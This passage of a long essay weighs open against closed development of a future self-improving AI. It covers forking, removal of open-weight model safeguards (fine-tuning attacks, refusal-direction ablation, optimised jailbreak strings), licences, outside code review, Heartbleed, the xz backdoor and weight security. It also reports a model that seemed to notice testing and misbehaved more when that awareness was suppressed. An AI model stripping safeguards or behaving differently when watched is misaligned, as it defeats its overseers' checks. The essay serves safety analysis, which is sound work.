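The volunteers also had little say in how Pluralis-8B was built. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, but a central service called the Authorizer decided whether to admit each machine and which part of the model it would hold. To protect the run from sabotage, the service could also check that each machine was running an unmodified copy of the software, so a participant running an improved version would have looked like an attacker. The volunteers contributed hardware and the organisers supplied the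 ideas, unlike in Linux, where volunteers contribute ideas and code but hardly any hardware.

### Whether programmers are still the scarce input

For language models, computing power is now scarcer than programmers. BigScience had over a thousand people but still needed a national supercomputer. Covenant-72B needed participants who could spare a server worth more than many houses. Raymond observed, in a passage Yudkowsky quoted in his plan, that a project loses contributors with each requirement it imposes on them, and supplying such a server is a very demanding requirement.

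Yudkowsky failed to anticipate this in his 1999 plan because of his premise about labour. He had dismissed the view that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would be enough, but language models have since got remarkably far with something close to that. They also lack the separate modules that his open plan depended on. Volunteers can't each write a piece of a trained model's knowledge the way they could have written modules for Aicore, because training produces all of it together. People can still contribute better data, training methods and tests, and Marin accepts such contributions. But testing a proposed method at a useful scale also takes computing power.

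A small team that once needed volunteers to write its routine code can now pay for coding agents that do much of it. According to SingularityNET, Goertzel has used agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in his AGI research and found them very helpful, though he felt he had to step in far too often to keep them on track. Such agents weaken the case for an open start more than the case for publishing a finished model, which saves other people the cost of training.

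The team of ten may object that a seed AI is different, since nearly all its value lies in the design and it may run on modest hardware. If so, the team lacks insight, which extra programmers or GPUs will not provide. An open project might attract the one outsider who sees what is missing. Raymond's experience with fetchmail is somewhat encouraging, because its best design idea came from somebody else. But that person had a working mail program to think about, and the team does not yet have a working seed AI to offer anyone.

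## Who controls the design once the code is public

Until the team of ten publishes anything, it decides what goes into every copy in use, because it owns them all. After publication, it controls only its own version. Anyone who disagrees with its decisions can copy the code, change it and carry on separately, which programmers call forking.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Similarly, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which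 the developer Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) helped to write, notes that a fix to an open-weight model works only where other developers choose to adopt it.

### Influence without control

The maintainers of an open project still have a lot of influence, because they decide which changes enter the official version. Linus Torvalds can refuse a change to Linux, but he can't stop a company from putting it in its own version. Companies often try to get their changes accepted anyway, because otherwise they have to refit them to each new official release, which takes more work the more the two versions differ. People who want large changes therefore have a good reason to work with the maintainers, but people who want a small change have hardly any. Deleting a safety check might take a one-line change, which somebody could redo in a few minutes for each release.

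Yudkowsky expected to have trouble steering an open project. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he predicted that Aicore's developers would disagree severely about how minds should work. He worried that Flare, a programming language he planned alongside it, would split into incompatible versions as Unix had, and that competing collections of add-on modules would split Aicore too. The project also had to keep moving towards a seed AI, so its leaders would need to persuade users to adopt each new version, including users who only wanted a better debugger.

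He thought that if the Singularity Institute dictated the project's direction through its position as maintainer, or through clauses in the licence, developers might fork the project and leave. The Institute would have "a great deal of influence", he wrote, but this "should not be confused with control". He hoped to lead by writing the best software, and expected the most talented programmers to care about the project's ideals.

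Disagreements about how minds should work are more serious than most disagreements about software. If Linux developers disagree about how to store files, users can end up with a choice of two methods. The team of ten hasn't settled how its system will represent goals, and a group that forks the code might settle it differently. Nobody can show which version is safe until someone runs a complete system. A dangerous fork could therefore come from careful people who think they are correcting the original team's mistake.

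### Taking improvements back

Yudkowsky wanted the architecture to be so open that the original project could absorb whatever a hostile fork added. If a company added its own tags to Flare to lock in its customers, the Institute could publish a library that handled the same tags, because the Flare interpreter was modular. The customers would then no longer need the company. He also proposed a "patentleft" licence, which would require anyone who built on Aicore to let open-source projects use the resulting inventions, even patented ones. A company could still keep an algorithm secret by hiding its source code, and the Institute would then have to reinvent it.

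This is a reasonable defence against a company that adds something users want, but it fails when someone removes a safety feature, because the original project already has that feature and there is nothing to take back. Making the official version better does not help much either. The fork can copy every improvement the maintainers publish and leave the safety feature out each time, so their work would also make the unsafe version more capable.

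The maintainers can win back some of the users who remove a safety feature. If users removed it because it slows the system down, a faster version may satisfy them, but people who object to what the feature does will keep removing it.

### One altered copy

The case for a closed team builds on this weakness. It assumes that the system's safety depends on particular design choices, such as requiring it to consult people before it rewrites itself. It also assumes that some people who receive the code will undo those choices, and that a single altered copy may be enough to do great harm. If so, the outcome depends on the least careful person with a copy, and the original builders cannot make the world safe by designing their own version well.

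Once the code has spread widely, somebody will very likely undo its safeguards. Suppose that each group with a copy has a 0.5% chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does it is about 5% with ten groups and over 99% with a thousand. People have already removed safeguards from open-weight models. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July 2026 the Hugging Face platform held more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. Most users of these models did not need to know how to alter them because, as Tse and colleagues explain, a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and release the result for anyone to download.

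A single altered copy of a seed AI could be a problem for everyone if it improved itself faster than anyone could respond, whereas an altered office program is mostly a problem for the people who use it. Current open-weight models provide little evidence of this risk. Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their list of risks because they knew of no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse. They did include deliberate misuse, where a dangerous copy needs a person to direct it. But current models do not redesign themselves, so evidence from them cannot settle whether one altered copy of a system that does would be enough to cause widespread harm.

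### Forking as a way out

Supporters of open source see forks as protection against a project's own leaders. In 2010, developers of the free office suite OpenOffice feared what its new owner, Oracle, would do with it, so they copied the code and continued the work as LibreOffice. Users of a closed program don't have that option. Leaders of an open project also have a reason to behave well, because everyone else could leave.

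*Transparent AGI* (Goertzel, 2016) argues that if the right small group would build a safer AGI than a large, mixed community, that group can fork the public code, benefit from everyone else's work and perfect its own version. Goertzel admitted that it might still be safer to keep a particular system in the hands of a chosen group, depending on how good the group was, how many dangerous outsiders there were, how much computing the system needed, and whether the rest of the world would start a fight over the secret.

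Goertzel's argument applies equally to a bad group, which can also start from everyone else's work and add improvements that it never publishes. The LibreOffice example has a different weakness, because the developers only needed good software for themselves and the continued existence of Oracle's version did them no harm. Forking an AI project would give people a better system of their own but would not switch off the one they were worried about.

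The usual reply is that people with a capable system can at least anticipate attacks and build defences, while people facing a secret system on somebody else's server can't. This is persuasive if defenders can keep up with attackers, but much less so if the first dangerous system overwhelms them. A fork is therefore most valuable to people who fear a project's leaders more than strangers with a copy. Whether that fear is justified depends partly on how far a small closed team deserves trust.

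Forks also need resources. The LibreOffice developers could carry on with ordinary computers. People who leave an open-weight project can take a working model, but they may lack the data or computing power to train its successor. If a seed AI ran on modest hardware, this would be less of an obstacle for good and bad groups alike.

### Safeguards that survive further training

A team that cannot stop people from altering its system might still be able to make dangerous alterations difficult. Researchers have tried to do this with open-weight models. Most of these models' built-in safeguards are behaviors learned in training, such as refusing harmful requests, and anyone with the weights can fine-tune a model until it stops refusing. People sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident while fine-tuning a model for an innocent purpose.

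*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, searching through 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack. The tampered model had to keep at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, because a model that complies with every request but has lost its abilities is of little use to an attacker. Tampering could push every model, including five with special defences, above 0.74 on a harmful-compliance scale from 0 to 1. One defence lowered the worst result by 0.12, but the defended model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, compared with about 0.45 for the ordinary version.

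According to Casper and colleagues, papers that propose defences often describe models that withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples. When other researchers tested the defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps, where each step is one update to the weights.

Most of these defences are meant to suppress something the model has already learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent the learning instead. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, filtering out documents on areas of biology that have legitimate uses but could also help someone make a weapon. Their strong filter removed documents containing several terms from a keyword list, which came to 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. In the final phase, a weaker filter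 that used a small classifier to check the flagged documents removed only about half as many. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with questions on related but fairly harmless biology. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on these questions, scoring close to chance in one format, but did about as well on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with defences added after training could withstand.

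A filtered model could still use the missing knowledge when somebody supplied it, for example in a document found by a search tool. Adding another defence helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents. The models were also small by current standards and had not been trained as chatbots, so the result might not apply to the models people use.

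Ten thousand steps would also cost little. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that somebody with suitable data could undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues had accepted that computing would not be much of an obstacle and hoped more that the data would be hard to get. The dataset and tests they borrowed had cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous data might be harder to assemble. In their own experiments, Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. Fine-tuning the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters, on the missing data restored the lost performance for about $80.

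Newer methods increase the work needed to restore removed knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless test subject. The effect grew with model size, and their largest models showed a 7,000-fold slowdown in learning medicine, measured in computation. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical documents, then added one step for every 50 steps of ordinary training to make the model worse at predicting some of those documents. A model with about a billion parameters then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. This 20-fold advantage was only threefold in their smallest model, which is encouraging for larger ones. Still, 2 million tokens is only about 0.01%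 of the model's training text.

Developers can now make tampering inconvenient for a casual user, but a group with modest funds, some skill and the right data could probably still manage it. The team of ten would gain even less from this work. Filtering training data keeps out knowledge, but O'Brien and colleagues found that it seems to do little about propensities, such as a willingness to go along with harmful requests. The safety of a seed AI would depend mainly on its goals, which are closer to propensities, and its builders could hardly keep it ignorant of how to improve an AI. If its safeguards were in the source code, an attacker could remove them simply by editing it. The team could look for a design that stops working without its safeguards, but it has not yet found any design that works.

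### What a licence can enforce

Developers can also forbid the uses they fear in their licences or usage policies. The licences for Llama and Gemma, and one written for BigScience, contain similar bans on harassment and defamation, according to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025). In the sample examined for *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), 17.8% of models had custom licences with use restrictions, and another 3.4%, all from the Gemma family, had a separate use policy. Most of Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, had a standard licence that allows any use, and their documentation did not mention Alibaba's usage policy.

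These licences rest mainly on copyright. A copyright owner can stop others from copying a work, and can therefore set conditions for allowing it. But copyright requires a human author, and the training process sets a model's weights. The courts have not settled whether copyright covers them. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) concludes that developers probably do not hold copyright in their weights, and that many use restrictions on open-weight models are probably unenforceable. Contract law may not help, because the person who misuses a model has often made no valid contract with its developer.

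The team of ten would be in a stronger position because courts recognise copyright in source code, though perhaps less so if coding agents had written most of the code. But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm, and the team would have to identify the culprit and find a court with power over them. Some open-source licences require people who distribute an altered version to publish its source code. They generally do not require this of people who run it privately, so the team might never learn of the copies it was most worried about.

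Restrictions also tend to disappear as people pass a model along. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) explains that a company that accepts a licence need not enforce it against its own users, and the original developer may be unable to sue those users. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that machine-learning licences that restrict use survive only 4.2% of the time when developers build a model into an application. Even very simple terms often go unmet. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that, of 462 items leading organisations had released under permissive labels, only seven included both the licence text and a copyright notice.

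A use restriction can still make the developer's expectations clear to well-meaning people, and it may deter an established company that wants to avoid a legal dispute. Hosting platforms can also remove models. Hugging Face removed one marketed for cyberattacks, as Stokel-Walker reported, though many other models without safeguards remained. *Don't Trust the Label* recommends backing a licence with a separate contract or with gated access, where people must meet conditions before downloading anything. The team would know more about who had its code, but the code would no longer be fully public.

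*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* favours laws against harmful uses over private terms of use. Laws can also make people responsible for the models they alter. Under the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI, as Tse and colleagues describe them, someone who significantly changes a model's generality, abilities or systemic risk becomes its "provider" and takes on a provider's duties. This would make someone answerable for the altered copy, if the authorities could find them, but it would not return control of the design to the original team.

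## Whether outside readers make early code safer

A team that publishes its code gives up control of the copies and hopes to get criticism in return. If outside readers find the mistakes in a half-built AI before anyone runs it, the finished system may be safer than one that only ten people checked. Some supporters of openness expect this because outside review has worked well for ordinary software. Others argue that outside review is the best anyone can do if nobody can prove an AI safe.

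Raymond made the argument from software in *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He named this Linus's law after Torvalds. People use a program in different ways and know different tools, so a bug that would take its author weeks to track down may be obvious to one stranger in a thousand. Debuggers also hardly need to coordinate with each other, so adding more of them creates little extra work. Torvalds corrected Raymond, saying that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands it, and that finding it is harder.

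Goertzel and Pitt applied Linus's law, the idea that bugs are easier to find when many people read the code, to AGI. They thought a closed team would struggle to get as much criticism as a public codebase attracts, and that outside theorists cannot find specific flaws in a design they cannot see. Even with a good theory of safe design, somebody still has to check that the program follows it. They admitted that neither open nor closed development would solve every safety problem.

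Linus's law works best when failures are easy to recover from. Raymond wrote that developers who release often lose less when a botched version gets out. A Linux user whose machine crashes can restart it and send in a report. If the first serious failure of a seed AI could do lasting harm, people would have to find the flaw beforehand by reading the code.

### Hibbard's argument

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, made the case for outside readers in *Open Source AI* (2008). He was responding to Yudkowsky, who hoped for an AI whose builders could prove it would stay friendly to humans however much it changed. Shane Legg, another AI researcher, had argued that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky replied that he only wanted to prove that its intentions would stay friendly. Hibbard answered that an AI has to implement its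 intentions in the physical world too, so Legg's argument rules out both proofs. He concluded that, without a guarantee, the next best thing is for as many intelligent people as possible to examine the design for flaws.

Hibbard thought publication would help even if a design could be proved safe. Mathematical proofs often contain errors, and he believed open publication was the best way to find them. A large community could also check that the design met the conditions the proof assumed.

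His answer to Yudkowsky goes too far. A programmer can prove that a chess program always plays the move it rates highest, as long as the hardware works, without proving that it will win. A similar proof about an AI's goals would be valuable. But nobody had one in 2008 or has one now, so someone needs to look for flaws, though not necessarily everyone. Extra readers help only if they find flaws the team missed and report them, and some may exploit them instead.

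### Anderson's model

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that, under standard assumptions about how software improves with testing, openness helps attackers and defenders equally.

Suppose a flaw causes failures at a rate of *E* per hour of testing. The chance that testers have not found it after *t* hours is e^(−*Et*). Testers find the flaws that cause frequent failures early, so the flaws left after long testing are mostly ones that rarely cause failures. Anderson, building on earlier work with Brady and Ball, showed that the remaining flaws in a large system together cause failures at a rate of about *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on the quality of the original code, so doubling the testing time roughly halves the failure rate.

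Suppose hiding the source code makes every flaw λ times harder to find. If this slows only the attackers, their success rate falls to *K*/(λ*t*). If it also slows the testers, their *t* hours equal only *t*/λ hours with the code, and the two effects cancel. (*Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (2005) corrects a misplaced λ in one exponent of the 2002 paper.) The table uses *K* = 50, λ = 10 and 10,000 hours of testing, except in the last row.

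| Who can read the code | Testing, in hours with the code | Successful attacks per hour of trying |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 50 ÷ 10,000 = 0.005 |
| Neither testers nor attackers | 1,000 | 50 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 10 = 0.005 |
| The closed team's own testers only | 10,000 | 50 ÷ 10,000 ÷ 10 = 0.0005 |
| Everyone, with ten times as much testing | 100,000 | 50 ÷ 100,000 = 0.0005 |

The third row is the most relevant to the team of ten, because its members can read their own code. Publishing would leave them better off than secrecy only if it raised total testing more than λ-fold. Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software. If λ were 4 and the team spent 10,000 hours checking its own work, outsiders would have to contribute more than 30,000 hours. OpenCog's history suggests that an obscure, half-finished design might not attract nearly that many. The team would also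 lose its advantage if somebody stole the code.

A large software company gains less from having its own staff read the code than the team of ten does, because the team has no customers to test its product. The company may have dozens of staff reading the code, but tens of thousands of outsiders test each new product without seeing the code, and their combined hours soon exceed the staff's.

The calculation so far covers only attackers. Secrecy does not protect against accidents, because a running system will hit a flaw whether or not strangers can read its code. For accidents, only the amount of testing matters, so even a few competent outside readers help. Hibbard worried about a mistake that lets an AI's goals drift as it changes, which would be an accident of this kind. A seed AI would also need access to its own code to improve it, so hiding the code from people would not hide weak safeguards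 from the AI.

Outside readers may not make code secure against a very capable AI. In 2002 Robert Bradbury urged people on a mailing list to choose open-source software, in case an amoral AI broke out through closed programs. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Use of closed source software*, replied that open-source security was "hot stuff when you're competing with other humans", but he doubted it would make much difference to an AI.

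One of Anderson's examples shows why he might be right. A system has a million flaws, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of searching to find. An attacker needs only one and will find it in about 1,000 hours. A defender who searches for a million hours will find about a thousand flaws, so the chance that these include the attacker's is about 0.1%. An AI that could search much faster than people would have the attacker's advantage on a larger scale, whether or not the code was public.

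### Where early code departs from the model

Anderson's result that open and closed systems are equally secure assumes that there are many independent flaws, that testers find them at random, and that someone fixes each one immediately. He expected the interesting differences to appear where these assumptions fail, and early code is far from meeting them.

Newly added code tends to contain most of the bugs, and in early development almost all the code is new. The team may rewrite half of it next month, wasting the time outsiders spent reading that half. Criticism of the basic design stays useful longer. There may be only a handful of serious design flaws, too few for a statistical model to be very informative, but one mistake in how the system represents its goals could matter more than all the coding errors combined. Outsiders could catch such a mistake from a written description, though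 they would need the code to check whether the program matched it.

Flaws can also be related, so finding one leads people to others. For about 20 years, banks protected cash-machine PINs with special processors whose design few people outside the payment industry had looked at. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Obscurity had kept away the people who would have reported the flaws early, when they were cheaper to fix. This is a good argument for letting outsiders criticise a design before people depend on it.

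Programmers may also take more care when they expect strangers to read their code, which would lower *K*. Anderson noticed that Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users and should have had far more testing. He guessed that Linux made up the difference through better code or more effective testers, but the number of reported vulnerabilities also depends on who is looking and what they choose to report.

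### Heartbleed

The best-known failure of Linus's law was in OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors. In 2011 a German graduate student contributed a feature called heartbeat, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. The code did not check that the stated length matched the message. Anyone could send a single word, claim it was thousands of characters long, and receive whatever was next to it in the other computer's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys.

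One of OpenSSL's core developers reviewed the feature, missed the mistake, and added the feature to the public code on the last day of 2011. The mistake stayed there for 27 months. Schneier wrote in *The Human Side of Heartbleed* (2014) that it should have been obvious in retrospect, but that none of the thousands of large companies using the software had taken the time to review it after release. Half a million websites used the affected software, while OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations.

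Two groups then found the flaw within days of each other. In ForAllSecure's *The Fuzzing Files*, Neel Mehta of Google says he was auditing OpenSSL "line by line". According to Business Insider's *How A Group Of Engineers Uncovered The Biggest Bug*, engineers at the security company Codenomicon found it while improving their own testing product. Such products send a program malformed messages and watch how it responds, which also works on closed software. So open code helped Mehta, but Codenomicon might have found the flaw without it.

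Mehta and the Codenomicon engineers, who found Heartbleed, had employers who paid them to look for flaws. Anyone could have read the OpenSSL code before then, but apparently nobody had read the relevant lines carefully enough. The code had mostly lacked the scrutiny expected under Linus's law until somebody paid for it. After Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation and several large companies raised money for two full-time OpenSSL developers.

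Repairs were also slower than Anderson's model assumes. Schneier reported that hackers began exploiting the flaw within minutes of the announcement. More than 300,000 public web servers were still vulnerable over two months later, although a fix had been available since the first day.

### The xz backdoor

In 2024, someone deliberately put a flaw in XZ Utils, a set of free tools for compressing files that most versions of Linux include. Its maintainer, Lasse Collin, ran it as "an unpaid hobby project". *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) describes how someone using the name Jia Tan began sending Collin useful improvements in October 2021. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to hand over responsibility. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could add code without anyone's approval.

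On February 23, 2024, Jia Tan hid a backdoor inside files that looked like test data. The release package published the next day contained an extra script to unpack and install it. The script was not in the public repository, so even someone who read all the source code there would not have seen it. On affected systems, the backdoor would have let its author run any command without logging in.

Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, discovered the xz backdoor 34 days after it was added. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), he reports noticing that logins used too much computing power and that a memory-checking tool was producing errors. A failed login took 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 seconds without it. Freund, who says he is "*not* a security researcher", traced the delay to the hidden code. Few Linux versions had adopted the affected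 releases except for testing, so the attack probably did little damage.

Openness helped both the attacker and Freund. A stranger could become a maintainer by doing good work under a false name, which is harder in a company that interviews its staff, though companies hire dishonest people too. Freund could trace the problem into somebody else's program and publish the evidence. With a closed product, he might only have been able to tell the vendor that logins seemed slow. But the discovery depended on a curious person noticing a half-second delay, which is not very reassuring.

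The team of ten could protect itself from this kind of attack by publishing its code without letting strangers change the official version. It would still have outside readers, but it would have to check every contribution itself, and a small team has little time for that. An attacker could also be subtler than Jia Tan, whose backdoor was discovered because it slowed down logins. A small change to how a learning system scores its own performance might look like an ordinary improvement and would not produce that kind of warning sign.

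Heartbleed and xz can't show that open software is less secure overall, because they are famous for being unusually bad and outsiders never hear of many flaws in closed programs. Anderson suggested a better comparison, which would follow a program that had split into an open and a closed version and measure how quickly each became more reliable. The two cases do show that anyone who counts on outside readers should ask who they will be and why they would read the code.

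### AI readers and computer-checked proofs

With AI, reading code carefully takes much less effort, and AI can do much of the work of proving that code is correct. Such proofs used to be rare because they took experts so long. Verifying seL4, the kernel of a secure operating system, took about 20 person-years.

A formal proof can show that a program works on every input the proof's statement describes, while testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. Someone writes down exactly what the program must do, a person or an AI writes a proof that it does so, and a small program called a proof checker examines each step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits language models because the checker rejects any step a model has made up and forces it to try again. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an early trial in which Anthropic's Claude could complete many difficult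 steps but still needed an expert to manage the project.

AI tools provide what Anderson would count as hours of testing to anyone who has the code and can pay, so the team of ten can run them in private and no longer needs a crowd. Attackers can also run these tools on public code. AI probably makes it easier to analyse programs without their source too, which would lower λ and make secrecy less useful. Open projects still get unrequested help, because outsiders can check their code without permission.

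Computer checking also weakens Hibbard's claim that open publication is the best way to find errors in proofs, because the individual steps of a proof in computer-checkable form need no human readers. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long and took months to verify, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. A few referees had read an earlier version in confidence in 1993, and one of them, Nick Katz, found a serious gap, so a few of the right experts were enough to catch the error without publication.

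But people still have to check that the proof proves the intended claim. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes using Claude to verify the mathematics behind a system called VEIL. The project uncovered a bug and took only one to two times as long as writing the paper. However, a mistake in the trusted base, the part that the checker does not verify, had weakened one of the theorems. The checker could not have caught this, because the weaker theorem was also true.

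This problem is much worse for an AI's goals. Programmers broadly agree on what counts as a memory error and can define it precisely, but nobody can yet do the same for "friendly to humans". Outside readers might help most by criticising the team's attempt at a definition, and they would need to see that definition more than the code.

### Flaws in what a model has learned

A training program can do exactly what its programmers intended and still produce a model with bad aims, because the aims come from the data and the training process and end up in the weights. Someone could read every line of Marin's public code and learn very little about whether its finished model would deceive people. Nobody can simply read the weights either. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* says of large language models in general that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

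People with the weights can still experiment by recording a model's internal activity, changing it, and seeing what the model does differently. They can also calculate exactly how a small change to the input would affect the output, which they cannot do through an ordinary chat window.

In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used this kind of calculation on Vicuna, an open-weight model, to search for strings of odd-looking characters that would make it answer harmful requests. Some of the strings also worked on closed models whose weights the researchers had never seen, including ChatGPT and, less often, Claude.

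Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models in 2024 and found that refusal depended largely on a single pattern of internal activity. When they removed the pattern, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. The finding was strong evidence that the models' safety training was fairly superficial, and it also gave people a way to strip the safeguards from other open-weight models with little computing power.

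Such research needs some open models, but not every project has to be open. The team of ten could learn from experiments on Olmo or Llama without releasing anything. But some problems may appear only in more capable models or in unusual designs, and outsiders cannot study those problems unless the developer gives them access.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, discusses Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for bad behaviour. The model often seemed to realise that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to this suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Outsiders who had seen only the model's answers would have judged it too favourably, and they could not have repeated the experiment because the weights were closed.

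Even full access leaves much unexplained. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a long paper by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, universities and nonprofits, describes what the field cannot yet do. Nanda's own team has moved to an approach that *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* presents as more pragmatic, built around testable tasks relevant to the safety of today's models.

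Researchers can sometimes find evidence that a model has a bad goal, but they can't show that it has none. Publishing the weights lets more people look for such evidence, but it doesn't give them a way to rule out a bad goal.

How much outside readers could help the team of ten depends on how its system will represent goals, which the team has not yet decided. If the goals are written explicitly in the source code, a careful outsider could read them, dispute them, and trace how the program uses them. If the system learns its goals, outsiders would also need the weights, and they would have to repeat their experiments after each round of training, because a model that looked safe before might now have different aims.

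## Whether a closed team can keep its work secret

A closed team gives up the help of outside readers to keep its design from the people it fears. This is worthwhile only if the design stays secret. An outsider might steal it, a team member might sell it or take it to a new job, or someone trusted with a copy might pass it on. Once the system is in use, customers can copy some of its abilities by collecting its answers. A rival can also come up with the same idea independently.

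Advocates of openness raised these doubts early. Goertzel and Pitt wrote that history is full of elite groups that were overpowered by outsiders, whose leaders were subverted, or whose members defected for power, for rewards or because of a quarrel. They did not think any group could be confident it was immune. In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) doubted that anyone could hide the first intelligent machines for long, because he expected them to appear in a rich and open society "with lots of whistle blowers". His argument is mostly about whether the existence of such a machine can be kept secret. A whistleblower can warn the public about a project without publishing its code, so the design could stay secret even if Hibbard is right.

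In *Transparent AGI*, Goertzel accepted that secrecy might work if a simple trick gave anyone who knew it a dramatically better AI. He saw a reasonable argument for hiding such a trick, provided one trusted the people who had it. But he thought a large system with many parts, built over years, would leak even from a big company's laboratory because employees keep leaving. He doubted that a secret government laboratory would do better, given the number of spies and double agents.

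### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with 32 experts and lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them against other targets. Some are mundane, such as exploiting outdated software or plugging in a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a device. Others include bribery, extortion, getting a spy hired, armed break-ins and military takeover, so the list covers everything Goertzel and Pitt worried about. A defence against one method often does nothing against the others. For example, strong passwords don't help much if somebody has left a copy of the weights on a less secure machine.

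RAND then defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Every level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What they can spend on one operation | One of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | A second proof of identity at login |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, never on laptops |
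| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; an insider has less money but more access | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Weights on a completely isolated network, except when in production use |

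RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. The experts mostly agreed about the first two levels but disagreed about the top ones. A few thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system would seriously hinder the most capable states. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless only the low tens of people had access. The team of ten already meets that condition, but it could hardly run the round-the-clock security operation that even SL2 requires.

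The leading laboratories have claimed much less than SL5. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced protections intended to stop criminal hackers and most insiders from stealing the model's weights. It did not claim that they would stop a sophisticated insider or a government that specifically targeted Anthropic. This is roughly SL3, with a gap in protection against insiders.

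### Why a design is harder to guard than weights

RAND chose to study weights partly because they are easier to protect than other secrets. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so copying them takes time and the owner has a chance to notice. Most staff can use a model without having access to its weights. The source code of a seed AI would probably be harder to protect, because it might fit on a memory stick and everyone who works on the design has to understand it.

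Two years later, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's work to the methods used to build models. The study consulted 20 experts, who worried more about people than about hacking, and listed 44 routes by which these methods could leak. Several of the routes matter little for model weights, such as a former employee remembering an idea, a stranger reading it over someone's shoulder on a train, or a friendly researcher drawing it out in conversation at a conference. Workshop participants said that some of the field's most important ideas could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

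This seems to contradict Goertzel, who thought a simple trick was easier to keep secret than a large system, but both claims can be true. Fewer people need to know a simple trick, and they may not need to keep it secret for as long, but one careless conversation can reveal all of it. More people work on a large system, and for more years, although a leak of one part may be of little use without the rest. The team of ten can't choose which situation it is in, since that depends on what kind of design works.

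Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most leading developers may already take the basic precautions for protecting ideas. They expect the top two levels to change how a laboratory operates, and some of the measures may require a government's help.

### Leaks and insiders

In February 2023 Meta announced its first Llama models and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted the weights online for anyone to download. In January 2024 a customer's employee leaked a model from the French company Mistral. RAND cites both incidents to support its claim that one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly.

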